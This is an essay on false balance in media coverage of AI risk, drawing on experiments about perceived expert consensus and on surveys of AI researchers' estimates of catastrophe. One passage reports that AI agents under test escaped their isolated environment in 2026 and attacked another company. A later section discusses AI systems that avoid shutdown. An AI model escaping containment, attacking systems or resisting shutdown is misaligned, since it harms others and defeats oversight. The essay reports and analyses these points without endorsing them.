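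*The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2012) describes a similar experiment with 320 undergraduates. Those who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines were safe and less inclined to vaccinate their future children. According to a conference summary, *Effect of falsely balanced media coverage of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2012), the students read real news articles in late 2011, and 80 of them read the balanced one.

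Quoting both sides tends to have a modest effect on what audiences believe. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) drew on earlier research on false balance to plan the experiments in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*. They designed them to detect a standardised effect (Cohen's d) of 0.34, which is a gap between group averages about a third as wide as the typical spread of individual answers.

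The vaccine experiments don't isolate the effect of balance, because the balanced article contained the false claim, an argument that readers of the article against a link did not see. Readers of the balanced article also had no other information. Someone who knows only that one doctor says yes and another says no can reasonably conclude that doctors disagree.

Older results were also mixed. In a 2004 experiment by Julia Corbett and Jessica Durfee, readers became less sure of a scientific finding when the article mentioned other studies with opposite results, but a comment from a disagreeing expert had no reliable effect. In 2012 Jakob Jensen and Ryan Hurley gave people pairs of articles that disagreed. Readers then saw the science as more uncertain on one issue and less uncertain on another.

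### Readers who knew the exact count

Derek Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, tested whether quoting both sides changes people's beliefs even when they know how expert opinion is split. In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), he gave every participant a table with the number or percentage of experts on each side. A control group saw only the table. A balance group also read one comment from each side, and Koehler told them how he had selected it. If people used the table properly, two hand-picked comments should not have changed their view of what the experts as a whole thought.

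He began with film critics. He recruited participants online, paid them 25 cents each, and asked them to estimate the overall scores, out of 100, that ten unnamed films from 2013 had received on a review website. Critics had largely agreed that five were good and had given the other five mixed or lukewarm reviews. Participants saw a table of how many of each film's reviews were positive, mixed and negative. The balance group also read excerpts from each film's most positive and most negative reviews.

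Koehler ran this experiment three times, with about 200 people the first time and about 300 in each repeat. Each time, the balance group's estimates differed less between good and mediocre films than the control group's, with standardised effects of 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59. The largest effect came when he made participants rate each excerpt before estimating the score, which forced them to read it. He thought the effect might therefore be stronger in ordinary news, where a quotation attracts more attention than a background statistic.

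The effect was small in points on the scale. In the first run, the balance group gave the good films an average of 88.4, compared with 90.0 in the control group. The balance group's estimates were significantly less accurate only in that run. Koehler excluded participants whose scores barely separated good films from mediocre ones. This is a problem because that separation was the outcome being measured, although the exclusion probably hid some of the effect rather than creating it.

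The difference was much bigger when he asked people in the third run whether the critics had generally agreed with one another. The average agreement score was 3.63 in the control group, 2.53 in the balance group, and 4.48 in a group that had read two typical excerpts for each film instead of two extreme ones. All three groups had seen the same counts, so the choice of quotations could make the same critics look more united or more divided. This matters for any producer who picks debaters from the two extremes of a profession.

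### Lopsided and divided questions

Koehler's other experiment is more like a news story about a disputed claim. The University of Chicago's business school polls a panel of economists from leading American universities on economic statements. For this experiment, Koehler chose two statements on which most of the panel agreed and two on which it was divided.

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Chance that two random experts give the same answer (worked out from the shares) |
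|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards | 93% | 5% | 2% | about 87% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times raises consumer welfare | 86% | 10% | 4% | about 75% |
| Automation is a central reason why US median wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% | about 35% |
| Raising the federal minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | about 35% |

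Each of the 393 participants in the final analysis saw one statement and the percentages for it. The balance group also read comments from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed. Koehler then asked how much the panel agreed, how likely two randomly chosen members were to share an opinion, and how many of 20 other economists would accept the statement. He combined the answers into one measure of perceived agreement.

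Even with the percentages on the same screen, people who had read the two comments perceived less agreement among the experts than the control group did. The gap was large for the carbon tax and taxi fares, where expert opinion was lopsided, and very small for automation and the minimum wage, where it was divided. This difference between the two kinds of question accounted for about 3% of the variation in answers that other factors in the analysis left unexplained. It was not statistically significant when the question about 20 further economists was analyzed alone, perhaps because people could answer that question almost directly from the table.

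On the lopsided questions, the comments also made the balance group less likely to say that experts agreed enough to guide government policy. Whether the percentages came before or after the comments made no detectable difference to how much agreement people perceived.

Koehler did not test why this happens, but he suggested several explanations. One is that people are bad at allowing for how the evidence they see was selected. In an older experiment, participants watched an interview with a cruel prison guard and generalised from him to other guards, even though they knew he was unusual. Two opposing comments may also make people picture two camps and estimate a more even split between them. Or open conflict may leave people unsure about everything the experts have said.

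If experts are divided on AI catastrophe, as Baum found they were on the larger questions about superintelligence in 2018, the automation and minimum wage statements are a closer parallel than the carbon tax one. Quoting one warner and one dismisser would then do little to make experts seem more divided than they are. The best experimental argument for tolerating such pairings therefore depends on how divided AI experts are.

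The argument is limited, though, because Koehler measured how much agreement people perceived, but not whether they forgot the experts in the middle. On the minimum wage, there was little agreement to begin with, so the comments could not lower that perception much. On automation, 35% of the panel was uncertain, but neither comment came from that group. A pairing could represent the amount of disagreement fairly and still leave an audience thinking that every expert had taken a side. Koehler's participants also had a table of expert opinion in front of them, which viewers of a television debate about AI rarely have.

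### Adding a statement about the weight of evidence

Dunwoody's remedy for false balance was to tell audiences where most experts stand. She helped test it in *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies on audience perceptions of (un)certainty* (Kohl, Kim and colleagues, 2016), which concluded that it could reduce some of the uncertainty people feel after reading conflicting claims of unequal merit.

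This is compatible with Koehler's less encouraging result, because a weight-of-evidence statement can help a good deal without removing all the distortion that balanced comments cause. Kohl and colleagues asked whether such a statement improves on balanced coverage, while Koehler asked whether balanced comments still distort people's judgement when the statement is as exact as it can be.

Three experiments on climate change by Imundo and the Northwestern University psychologist David Rapp (2021) had similar results. People who read a contrarian view thought experts agreed less, even when the mainstream view appeared beside it, and the contrarian's level of expertise made no difference. According to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, people gave the contrarians less weight if they also read a statement emphasising how widely experts agree.

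If the result on expertise holds for AI, viewers of *The AI Doc* would not discount Yudkowsky much for lacking Fei-Fei Li's academic record. Replacing him with Bengio would also have changed viewers' impression of the experts less than critics on either side might expect.

Television programs can also change the number of guests on each side. Schmid and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 887 people, using a mock discussion about vaccination against an invented disease. In some versions three advocates of vaccination faced three opponents, and in others five advocates faced one opponent. Participants recorded their attitudes before and after watching. The researchers found no evidence that outnumbering the opponents protected participants' attitudes, even when every guest spoke. A short warning beforehand about the false-balance effect did help, whether or not an advocate answered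 the opponent's claims.

The first experiment used 101 psychology students, and the researchers were cautious about extending the result beyond highly educated people. A warning about false balance also presupposes that one side has the evidence. Such a warning before a debate on a question that divides experts would mislead viewers into discounting a speaker whose view many experts share.

### From perceived consensus to belief

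Dixon and Clarke's results suggest that when people think experts are divided, their own beliefs change too. In their statistical analysis, the belief that experts were divided accounted for the relationship between reading the balanced article and being less certain about vaccines. But this kind of analysis can't show which belief changed first. The article could have changed both at once, or made people doubt the vaccine and then assume that doctors shared their doubts.

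In a climate experiment reported in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) measured perceived consensus and belief separately. They analysed answers from 714 Americans randomly assigned to five groups. Four groups read a mock news article in which climate scientists presented their research and contrarian scientists rejected it. Before the article, some of them read a statement that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, an explanation of how the tobacco industry had staged fake debates, or both.

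| What the group read | Average estimate of scientific agreement | Acceptance of human-caused warming (higher means more) | Support for climate policy (higher means more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balanced article | 68.9% | 3.40 | 3.55 |
| Balanced article only | 63.5% | 3.25 | 3.50 |
| 97% statement, then the article | 86.1% | 3.52 | 3.70 |
| Explanation of fake debates, then the article | 70.0% | 3.46 | 3.53 |
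| Both, then the article | 83.9% | 3.53 | 3.61 |

The balanced article on its own lowered perceived consensus by 5.4 points, which was barely statistically significant. Acceptance of climate change and support for policy also fell slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Any real effect on belief was small, though a larger sample might have detected one.

People who had not read the balanced article already underestimated scientific agreement by almost 30 points. Reading it added about five points to that gap. Critics of the coverage suspect that years of such articles produced much of the original gap, and they may be right, but an experiment with one article can't show that.

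The 97% statement raised perceived consensus much more than it raised acceptance of human-caused warming. People who read it before the article estimated scientific agreement more than 22 points higher than those who read only the article. Relative to how much individual answers varied, the difference in acceptance was about a quarter as large as the difference in perceived consensus. Cook and colleagues also cite earlier work in which learning of the consensus made some strong supporters of free markets less accepting of climate change.

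Vaccine research offers better evidence that perceived consensus affects belief. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* compared 163 people who read messages about medical agreement with 43 who did not. The messages raised perceived agreement from about 84% to 90%, a standardised effect of 0.60. They also reduced belief in a link with autism (0.55) and increased support for vaccines (0.44). The control group was small, but the effects were substantial.

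A six-point rise in perceived agreement went with a large change in belief about vaccines, yet a 22-point rise went with only a small change in belief about the climate. The two experiments used different scales, so the comparison is rough. Perhaps many Americans' climate beliefs were harder to change because they were tied to politics. The vaccine messages, which said that doctors consider vaccines safe, might also have persuaded people directly rather than by raising perceived consensus. Perceived consensus probably affects belief on some subjects, but a drop in it does not prove that an audience has changed its mind about the danger itself.

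### An audience for AI risk

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and coauthor with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke about the book at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department moderated. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after the talk.

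Soares talked for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions at the end. Survey respondents estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" if companies went on largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, so the averages below use each range's midpoint.

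About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed surveys that could be paired. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most kept the same estimate, 29 raised it, and 6 lowered it. Average confidence in the estimate also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
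| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern suggests that newcomers' views are the easiest to change, which would be a reason to worry most about what a general audience sees. But the fall among experts comes from two people, and participants rated their own familiarity only after the event, when the talk might have affected how much they thought they had known.

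The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of American voters agreed with the same sentence in a 2023 poll, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The room probably held few people who had little interest in the subject or firmly disliked it. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early or ignore the second, the answers from people who completed both would make the change look larger than it was.

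The survey also had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the social pressure of answering just after a persuasive speaker. Soares, the speaker, was an author of the study. Even if the change was entirely real, it is not evidence about pairing a warner with a dismisser, because Kestin put objections to Soares but no committed dismisser argued against him.

Kestin and Soares did not ask what people thought AI experts believed, so they did not test whether quoting both sides changes perceived consensus about AI. The experiments on vaccines, climate, films and economics can only suggest what the effect might be. They also measured people's answers soon after a single exposure, whereas someone who follows AI news may see the same confrontation dozens of times.

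Koehler's design would be easy to adapt to AI. Researchers could take a precise claim from a survey of AI researchers and show one group the distribution of answers, a second group statements from a warner and a dismisser, and a third group both. They would need to ask participants how much they thought experts agreed and how many they thought were undecided or in between. A fourth group could hear from only one of the two speakers, to test whether removing the opponent makes people's estimates of expert opinion more or less accurate.

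## How divided are AI researchers about catastrophic risk?

On Koehler's evidence, how much a pairing distorts expert opinion depends on how divided the experts are. To measure that division in AI, someone has to choose a reference group, the people whose opinions count when a reporter describes what experts think, and survey them. One obvious group is the researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences. About half of those who answered the latest large survey put the chance of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe at 10% or more.

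### What AI Impacts asked

That result comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, presents the fourth survey, conducted in December 2024. AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but its own 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

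According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the team emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five large AI conferences or in a leading machine-learning journal. About 10% (2,052) replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace answers criticisms of the method, gives the wording of the questions about catastrophe. In one version, respondents give the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Another specifies the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and a third adds "within the next 100 years" to the first. Each respondent answers one version, chosen at random, so that the team can see whether small changes in wording alter the results.

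All three versions include extinction and also any future in which people survive but permanently lose any say over what happens to them. The first version has no deadline or specified mechanism, so a researcher could give a high figure because she fears that some government will use AI to design a virus, without believing that humans will ever lose control of AI.

Respondents also answer a different kind of question about high-level machine intelligence, which means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They assign probabilities to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. In the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median respondent gave "extremely bad" a 5% chance, but gave "extremely good" 20% and "on balance good" 25%.

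### How far apart the answers are

On the first version of the question, the 2024 respondents gave a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%, according to Portfolio. Across all three versions, which 1,489 people answered, 51% put the chance at 10% or higher and 26% put it at 25% or higher.

The mean is nearly twice the median because some answers in the top quarter were very high. If the lower half averaged 3% and the next quarter 13%, the top quarter would have to average about 52% to produce the overall mean. The 3% and 13% figures are guesses, but any plausible values would similarly imply that a sizeable minority of researchers considers a catastrophe roughly as likely as not.

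Someone who sees a 5% chance of human extinction or the loss of human freedom hardly regards the danger as negligible, so the lower half can't all be counted as dismissers. AI Impacts mentions many answers of 0% and 1%, and those respondents are much closer to LeCun's position in Toronto. But the 51% figure doesn't show how many of them there are. It also doesn't show how many people share Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster, since it counts an answer of 10% the same as an answer of 95%.

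The figures changed less after 2023 than readers might infer from the best-known number. In the table, the 2023 median and mean come from Kestin and Soares, who borrowed the question for their Harvard audience. The range for the share at 10% or more comes from IFLScience, and most of the 2023 answers about the pace of development come from The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community*.

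| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment (first version) | 5% | 10% |
| Mean chance (first version) | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share who put the chance at 10% or more | 41.2% to 51.4%, depending on the version | 51%, all versions together |
| Prefer faster AI development | about 35% | 34% |
| Prefer the current pace | 27% | 29% |
| Prefer slower development | about 35% | 34% |
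| Prefer much slower development | about 5% | 9% |
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence is as likely as not | 2047 | 2042 |

The median doubled while the mean rose by about two points. People who guess at probabilities tend to choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the next. A headline saying that researchers' fear of extinction had doubled would be defensible based on the median, but it would mislead readers about how much researchers' opinions had changed.

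The 2023 range includes respondents who put the chance at exactly 10%, although IFLScience quotes the survey team as saying that those respondents estimated a "greater than 10 percent" chance. One version of the question had a median of exactly 10%, so at most half of the people who answered it could have given a higher figure, and a share of 51.4% must include some who answered 10%. IFLScience also calls the 5% median a mean, but the actual mean was more than three times as high.

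Researchers are deeply divided over how fast AI should develop. The team asked which global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and in 2024 equal shares chose faster and slower. This is a policy question, and Fleck thought reporters could fairly present two sides on such questions. Researchers' answers don't always follow from their beliefs about danger. If the same people answered both questions, at least one in six must have put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more without wanting AI development to slow down. Some may expect large benefits from faster progress, or doubt that a slowdown would make anyone safer. Researchers agreed much more about safety research, with 72% wanting more or much more of it.

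### The people who did not reply

Nine out of ten researchers invited to take the survey in 2024 did not respond. The most common objection to the survey is probably that worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, which would make the results overstate the field's worry.

AI Impacts replies mostly with evidence from the 2023 survey, in which 15% of those invited took part. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The team offered respondents $50 each, which should have attracted people with no strong opinions. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit because of the extinction questions. Only about a quarter of respondents answered the version with the 100-year limit because the team gave the others a different version, not because the others skipped it, as critics had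 supposed.

Committed warners did not produce the 2023 median by responding in large numbers. Grace's best evidence is that among respondents who had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans, the median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as in the whole sample.

This test only removes the most engaged respondents from the sample, so it can't account for committed dismissers who never took part. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich refused to take part because he objected to how the survey framed its questions, and people like him have usually thought a good deal about the subject. In 2024 the team gave people who declined the survey a link where they could explain why, but only twelve used it. Two of them mentioned the consequences they expected from such surveys, such as support for slowing AI down or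 the neglect of "systemic problems".

Grace guesses from a tiny informal poll that objections of this kind might account for 10% of nonrespondents, and she thinks the effect on the results would be small. She is right if a tenth of the nonrespondents in 2024 would have answered 0% and the rest resemble the researchers who replied. The share of researchers at 10% or above would then be about 46% instead of 51%. But this conclusion depends on the second assumption, which nobody has tested on the 2024 sample.

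Some groups were also more likely to reply than others. In 2023 women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia replied somewhat less often than average but gave higher estimates of the danger, so their lower response rate reduced the overall estimate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that surveys like this may also attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Such people might expect powerful AI sooner but still not worry much about its consequences, so it is hard to tell whether they would raise or lower the risk estimates.

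The team itself notes that the survey probably also under-represents researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems, because they publish less and less at the conferences from which the team draws its sample.

### Whether the wording produces the worry

Dietterich objected to the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the same objection to the 2023 survey, arguing that asking people for the probability of extinction in this way encourages them to treat it as a serious prospect. A researcher who has never considered the idea may feel that they should enter more than zero when asked for a number between 0 and 100.

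An experiment supports this suspicion. AI Impacts discusses a 2023 study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues gave one group examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people asked in the ordinary way. If AI researchers' answers were as sensitive to how the question was asked, a median of 5% would mean very little.

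Grace gives three replies. First, someone who thinks the chance is one in a million, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Second, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once. Third, respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of such machines gave about the same estimates as the rest, or slightly higher ones, whereas errors from clumsiness with small numbers should shrink as people think harder. The first reply is convincing for answers of 5% and above, but it doesn't show that a sample prompted with lightning strikes would have given the same answers. The third is weaker than it looks, because people who find the danger plausible are more likely to think about it.

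The 2023 answers also contain a contradiction. The median was 10% for the version that mentioned people's inability to control AI, but 5% for the more general version. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be likelier than all the ways together. No individual was inconsistent, because different people answered each version. Naming a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine, or chance may have moved one median to the next round number. Wording or chance can apparently move the result by as much as it changed between 2023 and 2024.

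Answers about dates are even less stable. The 2024 respondents gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they gave the same odds for machines that could take over every occupation only by 2098. The two questions differ a little, since an occupation is more than a list of tasks, but Portfolio reports that even the survey team could not explain why the gap was so large.

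The order of the questions might also matter, if early mentions of extinction made respondents more pessimistic. AI Impacts replies that half the respondents considered everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before extinction came up even as an example. That answers the charge that the survey is about extinction from the first page. But earlier mentions could still influence answers to the main extinction question, because it comes near the end, after everyone has read an earlier question that gives human extinction as its example of an extremely bad outcome.

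Grace calls the numbers rough estimates and accepts that individual researchers must often be far off, since they disagree so much. She also concedes that nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that some respondents' comments suggest the share is low. She defends asking researchers anyway because people used to say that nobody working in AI worried about an existential threat, which would have been reassuring if true. Rough answers can disprove that claim, though they are much less able to establish whether the right figure is 5% or 18%.

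### Likelihood and main concern

A survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by Cian O'Donovan and colleagues appears to show the opposite. When asked an open question about what concerned them most, only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how the team read and sorted thousands of replies by hand and found that this captured more than automated methods did. The team member who did most of the sorting found researchers' concerns "more plural, immediate, and socially-grounded than the extinction narratives suggest".

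The sample was larger than any of AI Impacts' own. But AI Impacts reports that O'Donovan and colleagues got replies from only 4% of the people they contacted, apparently discarded a fifth of the completed surveys, and did not clearly explain how they had chosen whom to contact. Grace is criticising a rival survey, but a 4% response rate leaves even more room than a 10% rate for unusual people to dominate the sample.

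Both results could still be accurate because they answer different questions. A homeowner may think there is some chance of a fire and still say her mortgage worries her most. O'Donovan and colleagues measured what came first to mind, so their 3% figure doesn't show how likely the other 97% would have said a catastrophe was if asked.

AI Impacts gave respondents to its 2024 survey a list of things that AI might cause in the next thirty years and asked how much concern each deserved.

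| Scenario | Share who thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes false information such as deepfakes easier to spread | 83% |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 77% |
| Dangerous groups obtain powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian rulers control their populations, or inequality grows | 69% to 72% each |
| A powerful AI has badly chosen goals | 46% |

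The researchers who gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment also ranked misinformation well above a powerful AI with the wrong goals. If the team had asked each of them for a single main concern, very few might have chosen the AI with the wrong goals. Yet nearly half thought it deserved substantial concern when they saw it on a list, far more than 3%. People mention fewer things unprompted than they endorse when prompted, so the open question probably understates how many researchers take the danger seriously, and a direct question about extinction may overstate it.

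A 10% chance of losing humanity's future is, by most ways of counting, far worse than a near-certainty of more deepfakes, so a person who fully believed in it might be expected to mention it first. Perhaps researchers did not because they place the catastrophe beyond the thirty years on the list. Some may feel that worrying about it is not their job. Others probably wrote down 10% without much conviction, meaning only that they could not rule it out. This last explanation best fits the rest of the evidence, including the sensitivity to wording and the identical median among people who had barely thought about the subject. Most of these researchers seem to regard an AI catastrophe as a real possibility, but few are preoccupied with it.

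A reporter could still use correct numbers from these surveys to write two contradictory stories, one saying that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of doom and the other that hardly any of them care about it.

### A broader kind of catastrophe

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures for the near future in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they surveyed 272 experts from many countries using the Delphi method, in which panel members give anonymous estimates with reasons, read one another's reasons and may then revise their estimates. Over three rounds, the experts estimated how much harm each of 24 kinds of risk would do within five years if governments and companies carried on as they were.

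For 18 of the 24 risks, the panel's average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome was 10% or more. The average was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at designing weapons, and 16.6% for the effects of a competitive race among developers. When the experts assumed that people would adopt practical safeguards, the average still exceeded 10% for five risks and was at least 5% for all 24.

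These numbers are not comparable with AI Impacts' results because "catastrophic" covers much more here. A harm qualified if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion (as Hurricane Katrina did), or did damage on a civilisational scale to something intangible such as privacy or democratic norms. Environmental harm and unemployment were among the five risks that stayed above 10% even with safeguards, and neither has much to do with the scenario that Bengio and LeCun argued about in Toronto. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, since a permanent authoritarian regime could be far worse than a million deaths, and that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to picture.

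The risks also overlap, so adding the percentages would count some disasters twice. An AI that helped somebody make a biological weapon, for example, could belong under dangerous capabilities or under weapons and cyberattacks. And the figures are averages. Saeri and colleagues give a range of 16.9% to 26.4% around the 21.5%, but this reflects how precisely they know the panel's average, and individual experts may have differed by far more. The procedure encourages people to reconsider after reading their colleagues' reasons. This helps clear up misunderstandings, but it may leave the panel less divided than the profession it came from.

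The study is therefore better evidence of which AI risks experts rank highest than of how many experts expect an existential catastrophe. If a newspaper reported that experts see a one-in-five chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, it would be using the paper's own term, but most readers would imagine something much worse than the minimum that counted as a catastrophe in the study.

### Opinion since the incidents of 2026

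All of these surveys predate the events that made the danger front-page news in 2026. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and about 700 of them attacked the company Hugging Face. Warnings from people inside the laboratories followed in September. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) covers the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon and quotes his colleague Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. AI Impacts' fourth survey came out that month, but its answers were already more than a year and a half old.

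Researchers may have become more worried since then, but the earlier surveys suggest that dramatic news about AI doesn't automatically change what they think of the worst case. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, respondents' forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2059 to 2047, but their median estimates of the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment did not change. The 2023 survey drew on more conferences than the one before it, which could have hidden a change.

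The only recent figures come from a small poll by the news site Cybernews, which questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* summarises the results. Nearly four in ten respondents wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. 30.4% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, while 33.3% found this somewhat plausible and 7.8% not plausible at all. Most respondents, though, saw the biggest dangers in how people would use AI and in its effects on society, and 48.5% expected its long-run effect on humanity to be good.

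In a poll of 103 people, a result near 40% could be off by nine or ten points in either direction through chance alone, even if Cybernews had sampled the whole profession at random. Anyone who had contributed to a paper on AI could take part, even if the paper hadn't been peer-reviewed. The poll therefore can't show whether support for a slowdown has risen from the 34% that AI Impacts found in 2024, particularly as the two questions differed. Respondents could also call the danger "plausible" while giving it a probability well below 10%, and the question assumed a self-improving AI. The eight people (7.8%) who called the danger not plausible at all are the closest any of these surveys comes to a count of dismissers.

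## Whose opinion should count on a risk that has never happened?

Critics of climate coverage seldom had to defend their choice of experts, because climate scientists had measured the warming they were explaining and anyone could compare their older projections with later temperatures. AI catastrophe has no such obvious group of experts. The researchers who answer AI Impacts' surveys have shown that they can build and study AI systems, but judging whether such systems will one day kill people on a vast scale is a different skill. No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody has a record of foreseeing one. The median estimate of the risk this century can be about 2% or 25%, depending on whom a reporter asks and how.

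In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how laypeople can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree on a subject laypeople cannot judge for themselves. He examined five kinds of evidence laypeople might use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Goldman defined an expert in the full sense as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions about it. He also allowed a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and how leading researchers interpret it, even if her own conclusion is wrong. Nobody can yet prove that they are an expert on AI catastrophe in the full sense. People can be experts on it in the weaker sense, but many AI researchers are not.

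### Arguments and credentials

Laypeople can rarely decide which expert to believe by comparing their arguments. In Toronto, LeCun argued that people will not build AI they cannot keep safe. The claim contains no technical terms, but listeners can't tell whether it is true, because that depends on how hard the engineering turns out to be and how tempted companies are to cut corners to compete. Goldman suggests watching how each expert handles objections, since one who answers every point probably knows more than one who leaves several unanswered. He warns that quick, smooth answers are an unreliable sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. Many people who argue about AI catastrophe in public have done so for years, and practice alone could make them fluent.

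Credentials are easier to check. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement among experts, since institutions certify people who have mastered the methods and facts that their members consider fundamental. The Turing Award that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared is therefore good evidence of their expertise in machine learning, but it can't settle a disagreement among them about extinction.

### Who knows the arguments

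In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed people with AI credentials about their knowledge of AI safety research. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students and the participants in an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% (about ten people) were AI safety researchers.

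Many respondents did not know basic ideas from the safety literature. One is instrumental convergence, the tendency of AI systems with quite different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, methods of supervising AI systems that are becoming more capable than the people checking them. According to Field's abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well.

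Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows five of them, with each group's average rating.

| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
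| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field describes two clusters of views. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, that they can switch it off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They also want AGI sooner. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

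These clusters are only tendencies. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, so many people could hold some beliefs from each cluster. If the same people answered both questions, at least one in five respondents must have thought both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them.

The respondents who knew least about safety concepts also worried least. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn a badly behaved AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises. If so, AI researchers at large would report more worry in surveys if they knew the arguments, and reporters should give more weight to the minority who know them.

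But worry may also lead people to study the subject, while those who find the idea silly never learn the vocabulary. The terms Field chose come from a literature written largely by people who take the danger seriously. People who know the vocabulary of epidemiology are more likely than average to worry about epidemics, just as people who know the vocabulary of astrology are more likely than average to believe in it, so the correlation alone can't show which field AI safety resembles.

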